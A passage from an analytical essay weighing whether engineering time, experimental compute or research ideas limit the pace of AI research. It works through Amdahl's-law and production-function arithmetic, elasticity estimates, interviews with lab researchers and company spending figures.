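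The 60% was an answer to a question about how much time a hypothetical AI system could save, not a record of a normal week. The 70% is debugging's share of coding time only, so someone who spends 60% of their hours coding would spend 42% of them debugging. Five of the eight answers were broadly in line with the 60% and three with "hours or days", so they seem to describe two kinds of job, and averaging them wouldn't describe a typical one.

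Owen's two accounts of the interviews also differ on whether senior people do less engineering. The full report says engineering was a core part of the work in most cases, but that people did less of it as they moved into management. The shorter *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes it as core in all cases, even for people who had become more senior. The full report's version seems more plausible, although someone else on the project still has to do the debugging that a promoted researcher may give up.

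### The missing time diary

No one seems to have published a time diary of AI researchers, or a survey of them large enough to give a reliable average. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens as a next step. People still quote round figures, for example that 80% of the work is infrastructure, usually without data and often without specifying whether they mean 80% of hours, staff, money or lines of code.

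Official statistics are too general to show what researchers at leading AI companies do. O*NET, the US database that Epoch AI took as its model, describes about 1,000 occupations. The closest match for these researchers is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything such a researcher does.

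Epoch AI's own list of more than sixty tasks is much finer. Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled the list from existing literature and brainstorming. They also rated how far they think current AI systems automate each task:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
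| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Lead the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The authors call the ratings quite subjective and want better methods to replace them. Still, the scale makes the discussion more precise, because "AI does the coding" could mean anything from level 2 to level 5. But a count of tasks doesn't measure researchers' time, because tasks differ enormously in length. If AI systems reached level 4 on half the tasks, those tasks could account for 20% of researchers' hours or 80%.

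The number of tasks also depends on how the list divides the work. It splits a task when AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and it is meant to be finer where the work requires research taste, because people disagree about it. Suppose AI systems lead 30 of 60 tasks, and someone splits one task that still needs human taste into five. The automated share falls from 50% to 47%, although nobody's work has changed. The list would be more informative if researchers reported their hours for each task. Epoch AI suggests using the list to survey researchers about their uplift on each task and to sort a laboratory's logs of AI use by task.

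Studies of ordinary programmers show how engineering could limit progress. *Time Warp* (2025) asked developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week, and how they would divide an ideal week. The list separates coding new features from debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), writing tests and setting up tools.

Results from such surveys depend heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites industry surveys by IDC and Atlassian that both put coding or application development at 16% of developers' time, and other work that puts coding at more than 60% when it includes debugging and refactoring. The 21 participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of a typical week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running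 tests.

All of these rely on people's memories. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, used a better method for part of its data. METR's researchers watched screen recordings of work on 74 real tasks and labelled what the programmers were doing. The same method should work for AI researchers, but their employers would have to allow recordings of screens that show trade secrets.

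*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) is the nearest thing to a research diary. It logs about 80 hours of work over ten days on a small study of exam questions written by language-model agents. Deciding what to study and how took 8 hours, collecting and formatting the data took 10, and building and running the software took 42. The hours are approximate, and one project can't establish an average. Still, engineering took just over half the time, even though AI systems helped write the code and the study needed very little infrastructure and no large training run.

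### What a time share implies

Suppose engineering takes a share s of the hours in a project and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − s) + s/k. The work therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up, also applies to research projects. If engineering takes 70% of a project's hours (an illustrative figure) and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the remaining 30% would limit the speed-up to about 3.3 times.

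Most of the benefit comes from the early gains in engineering speed. After the tenfold improvement, engineering takes only 19% of the remaining hours, so doubling its speed to 20 times the original raises the overall speed-up from 2.7 to just 3.0.

The next table applies the formula to the shares above to show how much the speed-up depends on the definition of engineering. It doesn't estimate the speed-up at an AI laboratory, because most of the shares describe ordinary programmers.

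| What counts as engineering | Share of hours | Speed-up if 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding or application development, IDC and Atlassian surveys | 16% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Writing code, 21 developers | 29% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Building and running the software, one research project | 52.5% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, 21 developers | 53% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
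| Coding in the broad sense | 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Illustrative share | 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |

If AI systems only write code faster, and people still debug and test it at the old speed, the gain is small. AI coding could double the speed of research only if AI also handled most of the debugging.

The formula can also show when two people disagree less than they seem to. One of Owen's interviewees thought that an AI assistant working alongside a researcher could improve productivity by 20–50% at most, and called even that optimistic. With a 70% engineering share, a 50% overall gain requires engineering to become 1.9 times as fast. A colleague who predicted that AI would nearly double the speed of coding and debugging would sound much more optimistic but would expect the same overall gain.

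### Where the formula goes wrong

The calculation treats all engineering as equally easy to speed up. If engineering makes up 70% of a project, and AI makes half of that engineering ten times faster but doesn't help with the other half, the project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Several of Owen's interviewees expected this kind of unevenness. One said that a bug that gives wrong results with no error message is much harder to find than a crash, and that solving such bugs would be far more useful. Another thought that help with easy bugs would still be worth having, because simpler errors would no longer slow people down.

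Automation also creates work. All four interviewees who discussed reliability worried that someone would have to inspect the output of an unreliable AI system. In METR's recordings, programmers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information when they could use AI, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. If such tasks add time equal to 10% of the project's original hours, the speed-up in the 70% example falls from 2.7 to 2.1.

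One interviewee argued that people who write the code for a new experiment themselves notice every decision they have to make, and that they need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. A researcher who delegates the code may therefore save an afternoon but take longer to understand the result. In the formula, the 30% that was assumed to stay the same would then grow.

The formula counts working hours, but a project can also spend days waiting for a training run. For example, a project might need ten days of work, seven of them engineering, and ten days of training during which the researcher can do nothing useful. It would take 20 days. If engineering became ten times faster, the work would take 3.7 days and the training would still take ten, so the project would finish in 13.7 days, only about 1.5 times as fast.

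AI agents already face this problem. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) recorded how agents spent their time on research tasks that involved training models. Waiting and submitting work for grading took 76–91% of the elapsed time in six runs on a mathematics benchmark and 63–88% in five runs on a software benchmark. On another benchmark the range was 35–95%, but the run with the lowest share, by GPT-6 Astra, also had 36% of its time unaccounted for. Human researchers would have spent a smaller share of their time waiting because they write code more slowly, so the figures are more useful for showing how a project's time is spent once coding is fast. Some of the waiting also came from the benchmark's grading, which a laboratory might organise differently.

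People work on something else while they wait. *why is machine learning hard*, an essay on Stanford University's AI site, explains that it often takes tens of hours or days to learn whether a fix has worked, so developers run several experiments at once. In the 20-day example, a researcher with two projects could work on one while the other trains, and finish a project every ten days on average. After the improvement in engineering, the same researcher could finish one every 3.7 days, which restores the full speed-up of 2.7. To do this, they would have to keep track of nearly four projects at a time, and the laboratory would need 2.7 times as much computing power for their training runs.

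The formula can also be too pessimistic, because people change how they work when part of their work gets faster. A researcher who needs a month to implement each version of sparse attention will think hard about which one to try. If each takes three days, it may be quicker to build five and compare them. Engineering then replaces some of the thinking, so the original 30% shrinks.

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a model in which people keep spending the same share of their hours on an activity even after they become much faster at it. If s is that share and k is the speedup, the overall gain is k to the power of s, which has no upper limit as k grows. With s = 0.7 and k = 10, the gain is 5.0, compared with 2.7 under Amdahl's law. The belief that experienced researchers spend about as much of their time on engineering as beginners fits this model better than Amdahl's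 law, although it is only an impression. The two calculations give similar answers for small improvements (1.6 and 1.5 if engineering becomes twice as fast), so experience with modest coding tools is little help in predicting which will be closer for very good ones.

Neither calculation measures the value of the result. If fast coding mainly leads people to run experiments that weren't worth doing before, the number of finished experiments will rise faster than useful knowledge. One of Owen's interviewees similarly warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the hours saved suggest.

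### Why laboratories don't simply hire more engineers

One objection to the engineering view is that the leading laboratories are rich and the world has millions of programmers. If a shortage of engineering were holding these companies back, they would have hired enough people to end it. They could also let university groups and open-source developers pay to test ideas, then adopt the best ones. On this view, laboratories have as many engineers as they can use, and something else limits progress.

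The objection shows at most that more engineers at today's prices and speeds are not a bargain. A sensible company hires until one more engineer would add about as much value as they cost. It would still benefit greatly from a tool that made every engineer ten times as productive for little extra money. The same reasoning would imply that rich laboratories already own enough GPUs, which few people who make the objection believe.

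Adding people also can't replace speed when each step depends on the one before. The researcher who expected five rounds of debugging for UL2 couldn't split them among five colleagues, because what to try in the second round depends on what happened in the first. A faster engineer, however, would finish all five sooner. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because it holds even if good engineers are cheap and plentiful.

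Coordination is another difficulty. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 50 has 1,225. Companies reduce this number by dividing the work, but an AI model is hard to divide because a change in one part affects many others. Explaining a small task properly can also take longer than doing it. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed communication, mostly informal discussion within a project, and one said unanswered questions from colleagues held up work.

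The useful skills may also be scarcer than the number of programmers suggests. Lambert describes the best researchers as people who have good ideas and can make them work on large systems. Few people have had the chance to practise the second skill. Two of Owen's interviewees said that much of what they know isn't available in writing. One dealt with problems in large clusters that a typical research paper would never mention, and the other was the person who reverse-engineered chips. The people who could teach new employees these things are usually busy with the next training run.

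Anthropic had openings for people to build training environments, and OpenAI had openings for chip designers. This is evidence against the strong version of the objection, that the companies already have all the engineers they can use. It doesn't show how much they would gain from hiring more. The number of openings also doesn't show what limits AI research, since both companies had even more openings in sales.

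OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 supports both sides. The difficulty of coordinating a large team evidently didn't stop the company from putting hundreds of people on the project. But if a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4, as OpenAI's staff thought, most of the effort on a new model goes into solving problems for the first time. A company can't easily hire people for this work, because nobody outside has solved those problems either.

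The market for reinforcement learning environments is more revealing, because laboratories are buying engineering there. Lambert reports that several companies selling these environments and related data have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He also finds the average quality remarkably low, and says countless researchers agree that much of what they buy is "frankly crap". The laboratories keep buying it because they see a clear return. If he is right, they want much more engineering than their own staff can supply, and good engineering is harder to buy than large amounts of it. His evidence is informal, and he thinks many of the faults are fixable. A few years of competition between suppliers might fix them without help from AI.

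The laboratories' plans also support this view. According to Ball, leading AI companies have staffs in the single-digit thousands and expect their effective workforces to grow to hundreds of thousands as they add AI agents. OpenAI had announced a goal of hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns". A company would have little reason to want so many if it already had all the engineering it could use. These plans are good evidence that the laboratories expect to use much more engineering once it is cheap. They are weaker evidence that a lack of it is their main constraint today, because an AI agent may cost far less than an employee and so could be worth running for work that no one would pay a person to do, and because such announcements also help to attract investors.

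## The view that computing power for experiments limits progress

People who think computing power for experiments limits progress argue that researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea such as sparse attention works, and that chips are scarce. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents could write code for far more experiments than a laboratory runs today, but the laboratory would still need chips to run those experiments.

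Suppose a laboratory sets aside 1,000 GPUs for experiments, and each experiment needs 100 of them for a week, so it can run ten a week. If its researchers can code only eight a week, engineering is the limit. If AI then makes coding five times faster, the researchers can code 40 a week, but the laboratory can still run only ten, so the number of completed experiments rises by 25%. The researchers can now choose the best ten of the 40, which may be worth more than the two extra experiments, but only if they can tell which are best before running them.

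Some economic models of AI progress leave out researchers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the rate of algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, so the assumption isn't evidence for the compute view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. Another is the compute that runs the AI agents. A GPU running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so a laboratory that replaces human labour with AI labour may worsen its shortage of chips.

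### Five researchers imagine a fully automated laboratory

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that AI had automated their whole company. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers. In the scenario, 30 digital copies with the same skills replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. The copies run on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate.

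Most of the five said the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. One thought it already was, because there was a backlog of jobs. Another listed many things the copies could improve, including model design, data selection and optimizers, but said they would need compute to test every change.

The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had bugs, and how much faster it would go if the copies ran every experiment at the smallest useful scale. The last two columns of the table show the answers.

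| Researcher | Speed of one major project | Overall progress | No bugs | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 30 in 10 | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5–2 times | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months, 10 in 3–4 years | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
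| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1–2 years | 5% faster | 15–20% faster |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, although the first researcher's three-year estimate implies progress only 1.5 times faster. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small for a 900-fold increase in labour, which supports the view that compute limits progress. But it would still mean 20 years of progress in one year, so we can't infer much about the speed of progress from the agreement that compute would be the main constraint.

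The researchers also disagreed about the long run. The fourth expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. The first and fifth expected the acceleration to increase. One interviewee, not identified in the report, thought the easy improvements would run out without more compute. Another expected a discovery on the scale of the Transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

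Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before AI agents could do much real research engineering, so their estimates are intuitions about a situation none of them had experienced.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts show that most research spending on chips goes to work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published their accounts when they went public. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models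 the companies never released.

These percentages are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Still, final runs made up less than half of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

R&D compute also costs more than staff. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, and its staff figure is what remained after subtracting compute, so it includes other costs.

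| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. The news site estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

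Anthropic says in the filing that customers want more compute than it has, and that it runs its chips as one pool for all purposes. The chips it uses for experiments could have served paying customers instead, so it must value the experiments highly. But high spending on compute doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck, just as long hours of debugging don't prove that engineering is. An extra dollar spent on chips might still add less to progress than an extra dollar spent on engineers.

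The supply of compute is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A compute bottleneck would keep research slower than better engineers could otherwise make it, but research could still speed up every year as new chips arrive.

### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a company gets from its inputs. A common type is the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests this version for algorithmic progress:

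progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here means the speed at which everyone at the company works. Doubling that speed is worth more than doubling the number of employees. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55 = 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45 = 1.37. Making staff ten times as fast would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

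Nobody has measured these exponents. Greenblatt finds both 0.7 for labour with 0.3 for compute and the reverse somewhat plausible. Doubling labour would multiply progress by 1.62 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. He trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30 times. Forethought's scenario is just within that limit if we count how fast the copies work and ignore how many there are. Thirty times the speed would make progress 6.5 times as fast, or from 2.8 to 10.8 times as fast with the other exponents. These results are all within the range the five researchers gave.

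The formula covers only algorithmic progress, but models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to algorithms. If staff worked four times as fast, algorithmic progress would therefore be about 2.15 times as fast, but overall progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. To double the rate of overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

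Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses the same exponents to show why a modest effect of labour isn't necessarily reassuring. Compute is tripling every year, which alone multiplies the combined research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast.

The spending figures provide a rough check on the exponents. If the Cobb–Douglas formula is right, a company gets the most research for its money by dividing its spending in proportion to the exponents, which in Greenblatt's formula means spending 45% on compute. The three companies in the table spent 59–75%. This suggests that compute matters more than his central estimate implies, perhaps as much as in his 0.3/0.7 version. The evidence is weak, though, because R&D compute includes final runs, staff costs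 include salespeople, and a company may be able to contract for chips much faster than it can hire good researchers.

### Why the elasticity matters so much

Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough labour. People who think computing power limits progress believe this is wrong, and they object to the form of the formula rather than its exponents.

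A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, allows for both possibilities. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input makes up for a lack of the other. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories respond by using about 5% more chips per researcher, σ is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. With L for labour, C for compute and c for the weight on compute, the formula is:

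progress = (c × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − c) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula doesn't work as written, but it approaches Cobb–Douglas as σ gets close to 1. It becomes much simpler with σ = 0.5 and equal weights:

progress = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Starting from L = C = 1, doubling labour raises progress from 1 to 1 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1.33. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and progress approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Coding help therefore cannot more than double the speed of research unless the laboratory also gets more compute. The next table gives results for other elasticities, with compute fixed and equal weights.

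| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is zero, adding researchers when all the computing power is in use doesn't speed up progress, just as extra bakers add nothing when the oven is always full. Below one, economists call the inputs complements, and the scarcer one limits how much progress is possible. Above one, they are substitutes, so enough careful planning can take the place of experiments.

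As with the time-share formulas, the values in the last three rows are almost the same when labour doubles, but range from 2 to 30 when it increases a hundredfold.

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which people often overlook. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is one divided by the weight on compute, so a weight of 0.8 limits the gain to 1.25 times and a weight of 0.2 limits it to five times. The weights represent how scarce each input is at the start. In a laboratory with today's chips and a single slow employee, hiring would speed up research far more than twofold, but equal weights on labour and compute would imply a ceiling of two. Using the formula therefore requires knowing whether laboratories are already short of compute or short of labour, which is much of what the dispute is about.

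### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems could improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, software of quality A improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is the CES combination of labour and compute. φ describes whether further proportional improvements become easier to find (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ allows for the inefficiency of working in parallel.

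Better software means more AI labour from the same chips, which feeds back into F. Whether this feedback leads to explosive growth depends on the elasticity:

- Below 1, it requires φ > 1.
- At exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − c)λ > 1.
- Above 1, it requires φ + λ > 1.

If, for illustration, φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and c = 0.45, the left-hand sides are 0.5, about 0.89 and 1.2, so growth explodes only if labour and compute are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu find the first condition fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

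To estimate the elasticity, they compared wages with chip rental prices in each year from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how much research compute each company used per employee. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in the model because it is negative, but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

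The difference comes from how each version measures compute. The first counts calculations. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, on the assumption that researchers need bigger experiments as models grow.

A simplified example shows how this reverses the result. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, the final training run grows 100 times larger, and each researcher uses 100 times as many calculations for experiments. Measured in calculations, the price falls tenfold and use rises a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. But a full-size experiment now costs 10 times as much, because it needs 100 times as many calculations at a tenth of the price. Each researcher still runs the same number of full-size experiments, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

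The second measure better represents what researchers need if small experiments are misleading, but the data for it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they applied one ratio to every company in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments by assumption, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs, although these figures use a narrower definition of training. Being wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, it would bias both estimates.

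There are only 27 observations, many of the wages are estimates, and the headcounts include non-research staff, so the results are too weak to favour either side. But they raise the more specific question of how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The history of language models suggests that size can matter a great deal. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by training small models with and without individual improvements. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together made it 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times they calculated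 by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained models of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a low level of quality to 29-fold at a higher one. When they extended the curves to the compute levels of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain.

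The second change whose value depended on scale was a correction to a scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers with more compute should use most of it to make models larger, and much less to train them on more text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 scale. The OpenAI team missed it partly because its experiments were small, and the two recommendations work about equally well until models get larger than those it tested.

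Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale (where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100). The total gain was 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, but it might be only about 20-fold with small amounts of compute.

If future gains are similar, a laboratory without large clusters will benefit less from new ideas and may also fail to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory with only a small cluster would not discover such methods, however fast it wrote code.

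However, the Transformer wasn't one of them. A modern Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in the small tests, so experiments using little compute would have shown that it was worth pursuing, though not how valuable it would become. The extrapolation is also very long. The largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level is about a million times the level at which the fitted curves begin, so a small error in their slopes would change the result considerably. The study didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks might account for most software progress. Its measure also excludes much of what engineers do, such as writing faster kernels and finding better ways to divide a model among chips, because this work saves time without reducing the number of calculations.

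### Getting more research from the same chips

Skeptics of the compute view reply that researchers can get more research from the same chips, for example by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number for how much smaller these experiments can be than full-scale ones and still reliably predict their results. If they can be a thousandth of the size, researchers can run a thousand times as many. This number doesn't affect the estimated elasticity as long as it stays constant. But if AI systems became better than people at making such predictions, their labour would produce more useful experiments from the same chips.

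According to Forethought's interviewees, small experiments are already standard, and the coding time for them usually costs more than the compute. Faster coding would help most with these experiments. The interviewees disagreed about how far researchers could rely on small experiments. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human ratings might do nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers could reduce the problem by looking for the smallest scale at which a method works, but they may need some large experiments to find it.

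Laboratories could also waste fewer experiments. The interviewees suggested watching every run constantly, stopping failures early and catching subtle bugs before a job starts. Some work needs little compute, such as writing better prompts, fine-tuning models for particular tasks, or building scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps).

The other reply is that better engineering makes each chip do more. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculations. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1–10% for the latter. They say experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

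For example, suppose a laboratory rents 10,000 GPUs for experiments at $2 an hour each. The chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion calculations a second, the figure in Denain and Wu's estimates, and the laboratory achieves 20% of it. An experiment that requires 10^22 calculations then takes

10^22 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.20 × 3,600) ≈ 14,000 GPU-hours

and costs about $28,000. Now engineers write faster kernels and a better job scheduler, which raise utilisation to 30%. The same experiment takes about 9,400 GPU-hours and costs about $19,000, so the laboratory can run 1.5 times as many. To do that at the old utilisation, it would have needed 15,000 GPUs, and renting the extra 5,000 would have cost about $88 million a year. If a fifth of the experiments had also been useless because of bugs, and the engineers eliminated those too, the total gain would be 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 times, equivalent to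 8,750 extra GPUs.

In Greenblatt's formula, the improvement in utilisation alone multiplies the rate of progress by 1.5^0.45, or about 1.2. The improvement matters more if labour and compute are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could raise progress to at most twice its original speed without the improvement and three times with it. Engineering and compute are therefore partly the same input, so a formula that counts chips as compute and engineers as labour will underestimate how much good engineers can help a laboratory that is short of chips.

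Gains in utilisation eventually run out, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. Meta reached 41% utilisation with Llama 3 after extensive tuning, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought laboratories already used their GPUs efficiently, especially in large experiments. If compute triples every year, doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% would match only about seven and a half months of growth. Peak chip speed doesn't limit the gains from methods that reduce the number of calculations, such as sparse attention.

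The effect also depends on how the company uses the savings. If it makes final runs larger by the same proportion, researchers who need experiments close to full size can't run more of them than before. In that case, they gain only if efficiency improves more for experiments than for final runs. This is possible, since experiments have more idle time and failed jobs to eliminate.

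## The view that ideas and judgement limit progress

A laboratory with plenty of chips and fast engineers still has to decide which experiments to run. Some researchers think these decisions limit progress, and that a few good ones account for most of the improvement in AI models. Engineering can still take most of the hours on this view, because a decision made in a day may determine whether the next six months of work is useful.

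Suppose a team has a list of 20 ideas and time to build and test five of them this year. One idea would double training efficiency, and each of the others would add 2%. If the team picks at random, it has a 25% chance of including the best idea. If its engineers worked twice as fast, the team could test ten ideas, which would raise the chance to 50%. If a researcher could instead narrow the list to eight ideas that included the best one, the chance would rise to 63% without any extra engineering.

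If engineering became four times as fast, however, the team could test all 20 ideas, provided it had enough chips. People who think ideas are the limit believe that the real list is far too long to test in full, or that the best idea isn't on it.

### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist before co-founding a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 the "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, while money spent on research might produce nothing. As a result, he said, everyone started doing the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he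 expects the field to return to trying new ideas, this time with big computers.

Sutskever listed compute and engineering as bottlenecks alongside ideas. He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. He thinks this has changed, because several major advances, including AlexNet, needed little compute by today's standards. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's.

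Patel replied that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how Sutskever's company would recognise the next Transformer among 50 ideas when its rivals had more compute. Sutskever agreed about the history but answered that his rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He added that a company doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove it. This explains how a smaller company could test an idea, but not how it would spot one that works only in small models. Sutskever also has an interest in the answer, because his company had raised $3 billion while OpenAI alone was spending more than that each year on experiments.

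He thinks the main problem is that today's models generalise much worse than people do, and he has ideas about how to fix it. He declined to describe them, so outsiders can't judge them. His emphasis seems to have shifted. His earlier interview with Patel, given while he was at OpenAI, has a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated". After the 2025 interview, he clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

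Lambert thinks ideas are becoming more valuable because engineering is getting cheaper. He expects AI models to become "superhuman distributed GPU engineers" within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that top researchers who expect AI to beat them at their own jobs are impressed by how fast it has improved at engineering.

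Lambert expects AI to automate some research. He thinks it is reasonable to predict that within two or three years it will automate pre-training research, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current kind of model. Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so an agent can try a change and keep it if the measurement improves. He doubts this will lead to a different kind of model. He presents his argument as an explanation for a doubt he already had, so it is better treated as an informed opinion than as evidence.

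### Two research questions and six days

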